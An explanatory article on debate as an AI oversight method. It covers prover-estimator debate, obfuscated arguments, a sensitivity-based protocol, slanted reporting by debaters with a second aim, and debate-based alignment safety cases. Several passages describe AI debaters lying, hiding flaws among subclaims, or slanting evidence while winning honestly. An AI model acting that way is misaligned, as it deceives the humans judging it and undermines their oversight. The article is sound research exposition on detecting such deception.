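Suppose Alice's argument has one flaw hidden among 100 subclaims. Bob gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and adds that one of them must be false. Alice's obfuscation now works against her, because she doesn't know which subclaim is false. She will almost certainly pick a true one, where Bob's number is off by only one percentage point. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one in 10,000.

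Honesty wins here under narrower conditions. The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds a good reply to it. Bob's reply may depend on Alice's strategy in a complicated way, so an honest Bob trained against one liar might do badly against another. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she uses, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities can't greatly change the conclusion. The number ρ measures how large the change in the conclusion can be.

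If these conditions hold often enough, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a tolerance that the designers choose. With ε at 1%, a ρ of 4 and three levels of recursion, the guarantee of 95% accuracy requires that each condition fail on no more than about one question in 25,600. Bob's workload also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so handling 100 at once would be infeasible, and Alice would have to spread them over several levels. An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the researchers corrected it in the July 2026 version.

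### The price of rejecting fragile arguments

In prover-estimator debate, neither a liar nor an honest prover can win on average with an unstable argument. This guards against lies, but it also means that a true answer may not be accepted if the honest prover has only unstable arguments for it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes this trade-off explicit. In its protocol, Alice again lists subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise, the debate continues on a subclaim he picks at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, so he never needs to know where the flaw is.

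They illustrate it with a claim that is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support it when no majority does, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one paper at random from her two thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. But if she says that exactly 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misdescribed paper is enough to overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The 100-step argument is equally fragile because every step has to hold.

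With a sensitivity of ρ and *d* levels, Bob catches a lying Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, and with 147 repetitions he catches her at least 90% of the time. Checking everything would take about 970,000 final judgments if there were 99 subclaims at each level. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both sides, so it does best against any opponent and on each individual question. This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate, and it would apply to liars nobody has thought of yet.

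The human judge in this theory never makes mistakes, because the judge's answers *define* what is true at the lowest level. If a real judge erred independently on 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice would get through all 147 runs without a loss only about 23% of the time. The developer would then have to tolerate some losses, which would let some lies through.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it learns about human judgment only by asking the judge questions. Better rules for such protocols therefore can't solve the problem for honest arguments that depend on every one of a great many steps. For those arguments, *t* is close to zero however evenly matched the debaters are, unless the honest side can find a more robust argument for the same conclusion.

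### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even under the doubly-efficient rules, a debater with a second aim can win honestly and still slant its reports. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who truthfully argues that a bridge is unsafe but slants the evidence to suggest that poor maintenance was to blame, though nobody had asked about the cause. If the slant is slight enough, an honest opponent has no grounds to challenge any single step.

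Their partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge a consistent slant over many steps, which requires more checking by the judge. In their model, a debater who reports without a slant then still wins at least three times in five, while one whose slant exceeds a certain size wins at most one time in 150. The lie doesn't beat the truth here, and they don't work out an equilibrium for debaters with two aims. But a liar who can't win on the main question might still gain something from the debate, and experiments that record only verdicts wouldn't show this.

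*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* combines results of this kind with claims about training and deployment. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. The sketch needs four claims: that the AI has become good at debating, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. It assumes, rather than proves, that honesty wins at equilibrium under the protocol, so it depends on the same conditions as that result, such as stable arguments and reliable judges. It also requires that training explore enough strategies to get near the equilibrium.

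The sketch concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly presented theirs as a justification after development. The objection matters for debate because people spent months trying to break the debate rules before they discovered obfuscated arguments, and a deployed AI could discover something similar after its developers had finished the safety case.
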